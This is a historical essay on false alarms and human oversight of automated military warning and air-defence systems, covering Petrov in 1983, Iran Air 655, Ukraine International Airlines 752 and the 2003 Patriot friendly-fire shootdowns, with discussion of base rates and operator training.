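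The 1983 warnings came from satellites that the Soviet Union had added to its command system only that year, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The older Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact. The satellites were designed to detect a missile's hot exhaust at launch, which could extend the warning to about 30 minutes.

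Sunlight reflected off clouds probably caused the false alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km up and viewed the Montana missile fields at a grazing angle. Its designers chose this angle so that light from the ground would pass through a lot of air, which absorbs much of the natural infrared background. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds acted as mirrors. High clouds had little air above them to absorb the reflection. As different clouds caught the light, the system reported more launches.

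Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, based on their analysis of the geometry. It fits with a change the next year, when the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup. Because the two satellites had very different viewing angles, at least one would always be free of reflections. Some later accounts, including Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*, present the sunlight explanation as fact.

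Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. He expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. The first reason was probably the best. A report of only five launches was much more likely to come from a faulty sensor than from a country starting a nuclear war, and Petrov's belief about how such a war would start did not come from the satellite. But he could not check that belief, and it helped only because the false alarm happened to be small. If the clouds had triggered a report of a hundred launches, the same belief would have been a reason to trust the alarm.

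The empty radar screens were weaker evidence of a false alarm than they seem. If the satellites gave 30 minutes' warning and the radars 15, the radars would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Petrov had 10 minutes to decide, according to Russia Matters, a website on Russian affairs. On those rough figures, the screens would still have been empty by his deadline whether or not missiles were coming.

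The radars did make it safer for him to wait. If he had wrongly dismissed a real attack, the radars would probably have detected it a few minutes later. The Soviet leadership would have lost about half its warning time, which is serious, but not all of it.

Sources disagree about how much depended on Petrov. He recalled that the General Staff were calling him for more information, so Forden and colleagues think the system may have sent them the alerts automatically. Russia Matters says that it did, but that Petrov still made the final judgment on whether an attack was under way. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, while Smithsonian Magazine says he reported a false alarm to his superiors. Pavel Podvig, one of Forden's co-authors, has since said it is unlikely that Petrov prevented a strike single-handedly.

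That seems right, since other people stood between Petrov and any order to launch. But nobody knows how they would have treated an alarm he had confirmed. Soviet leaders feared at the time that an upcoming NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for an invasion.

Petrov's superiors investigated his conduct, and he believed the investigators wanted to blame him for the faults of a system that the military had rushed into service. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he received a reprimand for not recording everything in his logbook, but no punishment.

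### The last seven minutes of Iran Air flight 655

In July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the USS Vincennes was one of the American warships protecting merchant shipping in the Persian Gulf. Captain William Rogers commanded the cruiser, which had the Aegis combat system. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

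On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired towards the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser went after them and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. Four minutes later, an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. Its route passed over the battle.

The fullest account of what followed comes from the U.S. military's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) compared the crew's testimony with the data tapes from the ship's Aegis system. The table shows both, with distances in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

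| Time (GMT) | Aegis data on the aircraft | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet, civil transponder code | Label it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | About 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | Send the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civil code only | Report a military code and an F-14 fighter; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Tell the task force commander they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away; one officer says it may be an airliner |
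| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Rogers decides not to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Begin repeated reports of falling altitude, at about 15 miles |
| 06:54:05 | Just under 12 miles, about 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

Rogers fired at what he believed was a diving F-14, but the airliner had climbed from take-off until the missile hit it and had sent only its civilian transponder code.

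### Where the F-14 came from

The F-14 label began with a single IFF reading. The ship's identification supervisor had a device that sent queries to an area he had to select and move by hand. He followed the airliner's track for almost 90 seconds but left the device aimed near Bandar Abbas. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered the query. Atmospheric conditions over the Gulf carried radio signals unusually far that morning, so the reply could reach the ship.

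The reply contained a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor thought the reply came from the aircraft that had just taken off. The main Aegis system, which matches each reply to a track, never matched a military code to the airliner.

The report of an F-14 then spread over the ship's internal voice circuits. Several people believed the ship's signals intelligence staff had reported it too, although the staff denied this. So they thought they had two sources when they may have had only one. Fogarty concluded that the staff probably did raise an early alert. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command and reviewed the investigation, thought the supervisor's announcement convinced the crew whether or not the staff had raised an alert.

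### Why the crew reported a descent

The reports of falling altitude are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose own display would have shown the aircraft climbing. He repeated his warnings whenever the circuit was free and ended up shouting. Three other crew members also thought the aircraft was descending, though they may have got the idea from him.

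Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already expects. In their view, the coordinator was sure an F-14 was coming to attack, so he perceived the descent that an attack would involve. This is plausible, but the specialists arrived only after the formal hearing had closed, and nobody can test what the coordinator was thinking.

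Fogarty also offers a more mundane possibility. The aircraft's distance fell from 15 miles to 14 and then 13 while its altitude rose. The coordinator may have called out only distances, which others mistook for altitudes, or misread his display and swapped the two.

A third explanation involves a reused track number. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, which was also tracking it, gave it 4131, and the ships' shared data network kept that number. The network then gave 4474 to an American naval aircraft far away over the Gulf of Oman. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the American jet, which was coming in to land on its carrier, but the airliner was climbing at about 380 knots.

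Fogarty rejected one version of this explanation because he found that the network never gave two aircraft the same number at the same time. But someone could still have asked about an old number. His timeline shows that somebody aboard the Vincennes called up the new 4474 for five seconds at about 06:52, when its speed was 448 knots. After the shooting, the ship reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots. The similar speeds suggest that the coordinator's warnings may have come from that look-up, but they don't establish it.

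These explanations are compatible. A mixed-up number or a misread column could have produced the first false report, and expectation could explain why people went on believing it.

### Why nobody corrected the reports

The large screens in front of Rogers did not show the aircraft's altitude. He could have checked it with one glance at a smaller numerical display, but he left those to operators he considered better trained to read them. He relied on his senior air-defence officer, who had a numerical display on his own console and did not check it. The officer had worked with the people making the reports and thought them reliable. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he testified.

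The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names Commander Lustig as an officer the Navy faulted for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. According to a copy of the Fogarty report, the Pentagon later ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure that General Crist had reported.

Rogers had also weakened the normal double check. Before reaching the Gulf, he moved his best air-defence officers to a different seat, where they also had to handle radio traffic with headquarters. A less experienced officer took over the usual air-defence position. In the last two minutes, that officer repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons while trying to assign a missile.

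The ship was also turning hard at 30 knots to bring its working gun to bear, which threw books and loose equipment across the control room. When one officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

### What the other clues were worth

Rogers had other evidence besides the altitude and the supposed military code, but most of it did little to distinguish an airliner from a fighter. For example, the aircraft had ignored repeated warnings. But the Vincennes sent seven of its ten warnings on a military distress frequency, where, according to the task force's own briefing, "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". If neither kind of aircraft answers, the likelihood ratio of silence is about 1.

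The other three warnings went out on the civil distress frequency. Fogarty thought the pilots probably weren't listening to it, since they were busy with the climb and air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, ran its own inquiry and found the flight crew properly certified and qualified (ICAO, 1989).

ICAO thought the crew might have heard the warnings and assumed they were for somebody else. The ship addressed an unidentified aircraft flying at about 350 knots, its ground speed measured by radar, but the pilots' instruments would have shown an airspeed of about 300 knots. An Iranian patrol plane was also in the area, and the crew could have thought the warnings were more likely meant for it.

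The best source of outside information was civil air traffic control. According to ICAO, monitoring the controllers' frequencies would have identified the flight, but the American warships could not do so. Fogarty found that each ship had one suitable radio, which was kept on the distress frequency, and that changing its preset channels could take an hour.

The identification supervisor looked for the flight in the crew's airline timetable but did not find it. The flight had left 27 minutes late, the control room was dark, and a difference in time zones added to the confusion.

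Ten civil flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, while F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day. But fighters are more likely to take off during a battle. Eleven Iranian F-4s had left the same airfield during a clash with American forces that April. Rogers had good reason to suspect an attack, so it was especially important to check the evidence about this particular aircraft.

David Carlson, captain of the USS Sides about 18 miles to the east, reached a different conclusion using similar but less capable sensors. He aimed his missile radar at the aircraft, because a fighter would probably detect this and react. The aircraft didn't react, and it was climbing steadily and emitting none of an F-14's radar signals, so he judged it to be an airliner. He recalled in a U.S. Naval Institute case study that the supposed F-14 had not behaved like a combat aircraft. He didn't tell the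 Vincennes, because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave Rogers a better picture than his own.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Rogers, because the aircraft wasn't heading for the Sides and Carlson did not have to decide whether to shoot. But it shows that the measurements available at the time could support the right conclusion. Rogers badly needed the opinion of someone who had not spent four minutes listening to the Vincennes's internal circuits, and a short radio message from Carlson would have provided it.

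### Whether Rogers could have waited

Rogers first heard of the possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He believed an F-14 might carry Maverick missiles, which have a range of up to 13 nautical miles. His own defences became less effective inside 10 nautical miles. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was just under 12 miles away. Given what he believed, he had waited about as long as he safely could.

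Fogarty concluded that Rogers acted prudently on the information he had, and that no American involved was negligent. The senior officers who reviewed the findings agreed that Rogers was not to blame but disagreed about the role of the altitude reports. Crist thought that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He argued that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and that a real attacker might fly inside an air corridor or use a civil code.

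Each of Crowe's points is true. But if none of climbing, using a civil code and staying inside an air corridor counts in an aircraft's favour, an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas towards an American ship during a battle can do almost nothing to show that it is harmless. Fogarty's report calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. It also says that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system.

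Critics say Rogers created much of the time pressure himself. Cox writes that Rogers moved the ship about 50 miles from its station that morning, was ordered back, and then turned round again when his helicopter came under fire. The ship entered Iranian territorial waters, against standing orders. Cox thinks the Iranian shots were probably only a warning, and reports that other captains in the area believed Rogers's aggressiveness had got him into the situation. The official inquiry focused on the minutes in which the crew misjudged the aircraft, and gave much less weight to the decisions that had put the ship there.

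The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists errors in the government's first public statements. Crowe told reporters that the aircraft was diving at over 500 mph outside its normal corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. Crowe also said the Vincennes was in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. The Navy initially withheld Fogarty's finding about the ship's location from the public.

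Iran regarded the shooting as deliberate and in December 1988 asked the ICAO council to condemn it. Fogarty's evidence strongly suggests that it was a mistake. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences prepared for retaliation. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guard unit near Tehran fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just taken off for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. Iran blamed a technical fault for three days before admitting that it had shot the plane down.

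The official explanation, in the March 2021 final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, is that the unit had moved its mobile launcher and failed to realign the radar with north, so every direction the operator saw was off by 107 degrees. The radar detected an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport but displayed it as an object approaching the capital from the south-west.

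According to the board, the operator tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Procedure required him to hold fire unless he received approval. He fired without approval less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and fired again about half a minute later.

The operator relied on the coordination centre for independent information. The military had to clear civil departures that night, and it had cleared this one, so somebody on the Iranian side knew that the airliner was there. But the operator's connection to the centre had failed, leaving him with only a misaligned display. He could have found out that the radar was wrong only by checking its alignment or noticing that no known airliner appeared where one should have been.

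According to the official account, a rule required the operator to hold fire if his message failed to get through, but he took the failure to mean that the decision was his. If he believed that a cruise missile was seconds from Tehran, holding fire would have seemed very dangerous, which is presumably why a rule was needed.

The countries that lost citizens did not accept the report as a full explanation. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, called it an attempt to clear Iran, and Canadian ministers said it lacked hard evidence. Canada's accident investigators objected that it described the missile strike without properly explaining why it happened. The board, an Iranian state body, was examining a shootdown by Iran's own forces, and outsiders could not question the operator or inspect the launcher. The account of the misaligned radar therefore rests heavily on what the Iranian military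 told the board.

A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible, including for leaving the airspace open to airliners while the air defences were on alert. Whether or not the operator's story is true, closing the airspace for a few hours would have removed the airliners he could mistake for missiles. In 2023, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice over the shootdown.

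### Did people catch the machines' errors?

Only Petrov, in 1983, corrected a machine's error. Aboard the Vincennes in 1988, the main system had the right altitude and code, but the people using it replaced them with wrong ones. In Iran in 2020, according to the official account, people set up the radar incorrectly, and the operator then trusted what it showed.

| | Information from outside the suspect source | Time to judge | Cost of waiting |
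|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | A belief about how a nuclear war would start; radars a few minutes later | About 10 minutes | Less warning, but another sensor would still report |
| Rogers, 1988 | Flight schedule in the room and a dissenting frigate nearby, neither of which helped him | Under 4 minutes | Possible missile attack on his ship |
| Iranian operator, 2020 | None after the message failed | Under 1 minute | Possible strike on Tehran |

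Petrov had the most time and could wait most safely, so good judgment was not the only difference between him and the other two. A calm officer in Rogers's position might not have done as well as Petrov. But Carlson had no more outside information than Rogers and still recognised the airliner, so a person's expectations matter even when the data are good.

Three famous incidents cannot show how often people correct machines, because officers who quietly dismiss a false alarm or accept a correct one rarely become known. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, are better evidence on that question. The crew of the Vincennes, however, accepted one wrong reading from a secondary device and then trusted one another over the main system, so a warning not to rely too much on computers would not have helped them.

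Most of Fogarty's recommendations were more practical. He wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF device follow the selected track automatically. He also suggested exercises in which some incoming drones would fly like airliners and send civil codes, so that crews could practise holding fire.

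## Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

Fifteen years after Fogarty recommended that crews practise holding fire, American Patriot missile crews went to war in Iraq with little training on false alarms. During the invasion, Patriot batteries fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed all of them. They also shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen.

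The errors in the Patriot cases began in the radar or its software, whereas the crew introduced the error aboard the Vincennes. The Patriot crews had little time or encouragement to question the errors.

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a van where two soldiers watch the screens. A battalion command post, the Information and Coordination Central, links several batteries. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop".

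### A jet that descended like a missile

The best public account of the British loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second aircraft in a pair. Its pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft. Both crew members died instantly.

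The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, their screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on a radar's transmissions, heading straight for them. They sent an IFF query and received no reply. They then fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals. The difference matters because the crew might have had time to ask a neighbouring battery about the track in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The Ministry's figure is probably more reliable, because the British inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's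 data recorder. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### Criteria written for the whole world's missiles

Patriot's software recognises a hostile missile by its flight profile and other characteristics. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because the programmers based them on the many types available worldwide.

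An anti-radiation missile must descend towards the radar it attacks, and a jet landing near that radar also descends towards it. These missiles vary in speed, height and angle of descent, so criteria that cover every type must include a wide range of each. The Patriot's criteria were wide enough that a returning Tornado also met them.

In the notation of the first section, each missile type adds measurements to the set A that the software classifies as a threat. A larger set raises the false-alarm rate H(A), but it raises the detection rate T(A) only if the enemy has that missile. As an invented example, suppose the software has one rule for each of ten missile types, and each rule matches a different 0.1% of friendly descents. Together the rules mislabel 1% of friendly descents as threats. If the enemy has only two of the types, dropping the other eight rules cuts this to 0.2% without lowering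 the detection rate.

Intelligence about the enemy's arsenal could be wrong, which is a reasonable argument for some margin in the criteria. But the British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, given the known threat from Iraq. Planners could have made that change before the war, but a minute was too little time for the two soldiers in the van to make it.

Crews may also have counted the same evidence twice. The software used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for labeling an object a missile. A crew that saw the missile symbol and then noted the missing reply may have taken the missing reply as further confirmation, although the label already depended on it.

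### A transponder that failed without warning

Ground staff checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, before the engines started and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft reported no fault, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission.

The Tornado's IFF most likely failed because of a power failure, and some power failures might not show in the cockpit. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft that lost their IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew about the fault.

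The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted this as a contributory factor. Mode 1 might not have saved the Tornado, because a power failure could have disabled that mode too.

People who knew which aircraft were returning had a better chance of identifying the aircraft correctly. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft that had no working IFF if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

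American investigators put more weight on the transponder. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the transponder's failure led Patriot to misidentify the jet, and found no negligence by the crew. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the criteria, the crew's training and the Tornado's route, which planners had set without allowing for the Patriot batteries.

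The British account seems more useful for preventing another accident. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) applies a method that treats accidents as products of unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. The Tornado shootdown fits that description, since only the transponder had broken. The software applied its criteria, the crew followed their rules, and the pilot kept to the published speeds and heights.

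### The F-16 that fired first

The next day, 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the crew in Kuwait had mistaken the Tornado for. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon tester, thought the pilot knew that a missile radar was tracking him but perhaps not whether it was friendly or enemy. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, that the pilot "did the right thing". In a press article copied by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who was at the battery, recalled that the people around him thought the explosion was Iraqi mortar fire.

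### The loss of the F/A-18

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down one of two U.S. Navy F/A-18s returning from central Iraq to their aircraft carrier, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish a summary of its investigation. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the investigation's main findings.

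One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which labeled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command post ordered a launch. The summary does not explain how three groups of people mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

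The batteries used the same kind of radar and software, and each crew heard what the others had reported, so the reports were not independent and the second may have added little evidence.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, an essay for the Center for a New American Security, describes the launch differently. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could check again before firing, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. When the track appeared, the officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

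A precaution meant to prevent a shootdown had created a new way to cause one. The officer either did not know what his order would do or forgot in the rush.

Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, gives a similar account based on unnamed sources. He had spent weeks with the battalion but left before the shootdown. According to his sources, the operators could have called up extra data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone looked at it.

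### False tracks and what caused them

Riggs had seen missile symbols appear on the battalion's screens in Kuwait before the invasion when no missile was in the air. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly fired at a Navy jet. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a Military.com article, reports that false tracks appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion, though this claim comes from Riggs's own reporting.

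An internal Army report supports part of his account. It says that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the war and that nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. According to Riggs, a Raytheon trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

Hawley attributes the false track in White's case to electromagnetic interference. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If a pulse from another radar on a similar frequency arrives while the first is receiving, the receiver may process it as an echo and calculate a position for an object that doesn't exist. A run of such errors can look like a moving object. Radars are more likely to interfere with each other when they are close together, and the coalition brought about 60 Patriot batteries to the war.

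John Pike, who ran the research website GlobalSecurity.org, told Riggs that another problem might be several radars each reporting a separate track and confusing the computer that combined them. This could happen without a false echo if the computer failed to recognise that several reports described the same object.

The batteries either misclassified White's jet or fired at a false track caused by interference. In the second case, by Hawley's account, the missile switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and steered into the F/A-18 because it happened to be there. The check on speed would have exposed a mislabelled jet, but it might not have exposed a false track, whose apparent speed is calculated from false positions.

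| Claim about the F/A-18 | How well established |
|---|---|
| Patriot missiles destroyed the jet | Established by Central Command |
| Two batteries and the command post believed they were tracking a missile | Established by Central Command |
| An order to ready the launchers set off an automatic launch | Reported by Hawley and by Riggs's unnamed sources; Central Command says the command post ordered the launch |
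| Radar interference created the track | Stated by Hawley; his own 2007 review says the system misclassified the jet |
| The missile's seeker found the jet by chance | Inferred by Hawley from the false track |

Better records might have settled the question, but none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, according to Riggs.

His sources also describe two times when people caught the error. The second F/A-18's symbol also changed to that of a missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south. That crew had an order to launch, but it was farther from the supposed threat and had time to examine the flight data, so its officers waited. The day after White's death, the screens of the battery involved showed 15 missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command post and had authority to fire, but its officers held back because they no longer trusted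 the system.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights.

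Counting each sortie as one object, the odds that a given object was one of the nine missiles were 9 to 41,000, or about 1 to 4,600. The system in the first section flags 95% of threats and 5% of harmless objects, so by the base-rate rule, a flag multiplies those odds by 19. Only about 0.4% of its flags would be right here. For half the flags to be right, a system that caught every missile could mistake at most one sortie in 4,600 for a missile. For 95% to be right, it could mistake at most about one in 87,000.

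The real combination of software, crews and procedures did much better than the example. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, but those were still two of its 11 engagements.

Sorties measure exposure only roughly, because many aircraft never flew near a Patriot battery, while others passed several and appeared on each one's radar many times. The Defense Science Board thought possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so even a very rare failure could kill somebody. The base rate also changed from hour to hour. A missile symbol was more likely to be correct minutes after a confirmed Iraqi launch than on a quiet night.

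Anti-radiation missile labels were even less likely to be correct. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, reports a Central Command spokeswoman's list of the weapons Iraq fired at coalition forces and Kuwait. The list includes ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile, but no anti-radiation missiles. If the list was complete, the base rate for the type of missile the Tornado was mistaken for was zero, and every such label in the war was false. The Patriot crew could not have known this, but it supports the British board's complaint that the criteria ignored what weapons Iraq had.

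The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, the links between Patriot and other air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's way of operating suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. The panel described this way of operating as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software, and recommended more operator control.

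### What the 18% figure counts

Hawley's 2007 review puts Patriot's friendly-fire rate at 18%, based on two friendly aircraft out of 11 engagements by American Patriot units. The figure doesn't measure what share of the friendly aircraft Patriot detected were shot down, or what share of its missile labels were wrong. Label errors were probably far more common, since crews dismissed many false tracks without firing. The figure also excludes the F-16 incident, because in that case the aircraft fired at the battery.

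Two events are also too few to estimate a long-run rate, so the figure, though a fair description of what happened in 2003, is a poor forecast for another war. Treating the 11 engagements as independent trials gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%.

### Why monitoring can be harder than operating

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns. He argues that automation replaced the Patriot crews' job with a more difficult one.

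A soldier who operates a system by hand makes frequent small decisions, and so knows what is in the sky and how the equipment behaves. A soldier who only monitors the system may watch for days without having to act, then has to notice that something is wrong, work out why and intervene before the missile launches. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Attention fades during the long quiet periods, as do skills that go unused.

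Combat experience could not have filled the gap, because there were nine ballistic missiles and some 60 batteries, so most crews probably never fired at a real one.

Hawley concludes that a monitor needs deeper training than an operator. The monitor has to understand how the software assigns labels and where it tends to fail, and has to practise on difficult cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead cut training and assigned less experienced people to crews. Its own investigators criticised the training as "rote drills". Hawley thinks crews trained this way become brittle, as software does, and cope badly with anything outside the drill. He regards a system with an inadequately trained crew as fully automatic in practice, whatever the policy on human control.

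The history of the automatic mode makes the neglect look worse. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles that worked at the edge of space, where few objects could be friendly aircraft. When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the guidance to crews was not to use the mode. The Army relied on it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 and became more confident in it, although Patriots had fired at false targets in that war, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Later tests showed that the software could misclassify aircraft, but crew training did not cover this.

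Hawley had described the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, so his explanation isn't just hindsight, but it rests on one system's history and on research in other fields. Nobody gave the same tracks to well-trained and poorly trained crews in 2003, so we don't know how much difference better training would have made. Hawley wrote in 2017 that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job, and that reliable supervision of a complex automatic system may be too much to expect of people. If he is right, training alone cannot solve the problem.

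### When seconds count

One objection to more human control is that a crew may not have time for it. Hawley accepts that a person cannot approve each step of an engagement with a ballistic missile, and that many missiles at once could overwhelm a crew. In that situation, operators who trust the system too little can lose the battle.

Recent combat supports him on the need for speed. In June 2025, American and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated an Iranian ballistic-missile attack on Al Udeid air base without American or Qatari casualties, according to U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). General Caine recounted in TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched* that about 44 American soldiers were left to defend the base, and that the oldest was 28. A young crew with a highly automated system can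 evidently stop missiles, but the success at Al Udeid does not show whether such a crew can also recognise a friendly jet with a dead transponder.

The need for speed is a weaker defence of the 2003 shootdowns. No rule protected the Tornado's crew by limiting automatic trust to the threats that required it, and the battery had perhaps a minute in which waiting would probably have cleared the false label. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, but tighter criteria and a working link to headquarters would not have delayed the response. The F/A-18 is a harder case because the system labelled it, or the false track near it, as a ballistic missile, so a rule requiring human approval only for slower threats would not have protected White.

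### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. Hawley thinks waiting for approval is often too slow against ballistic missiles. The restriction had no real test in Iraq, because no more missiles came and Patriot did not fire again in that war. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended a two-way IFF check after take-off for every aircraft, and a modification to the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. Both measures address the silent fault directly, and the Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command posts and software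 that classifies objects better and matches tracks from different sensors. It says the changes had already improved performance but gives no measurements.

The most informative evidence is a 2006 test of new Patriot software and a larger battalion fire-control centre, meant to let more people see the battle before a shot was fired. Hawley's team took part. Simulated friendly-fire losses were still "all-too-frequent", as were conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and broken network links. The crews were also poorly prepared, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the software and how much to training. Either way, the test did not show that the Army had fixed the problem. According to Hawley, the request to release the software to units mostly left out the human errors.

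By 2017, he saw some improvement. The Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, and taught operators to question the system's labels. But it had not made the training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors kept occurring in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

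## Friendly aircraft shot down in the Red Sea in 2024 and over Kuwait in 2026

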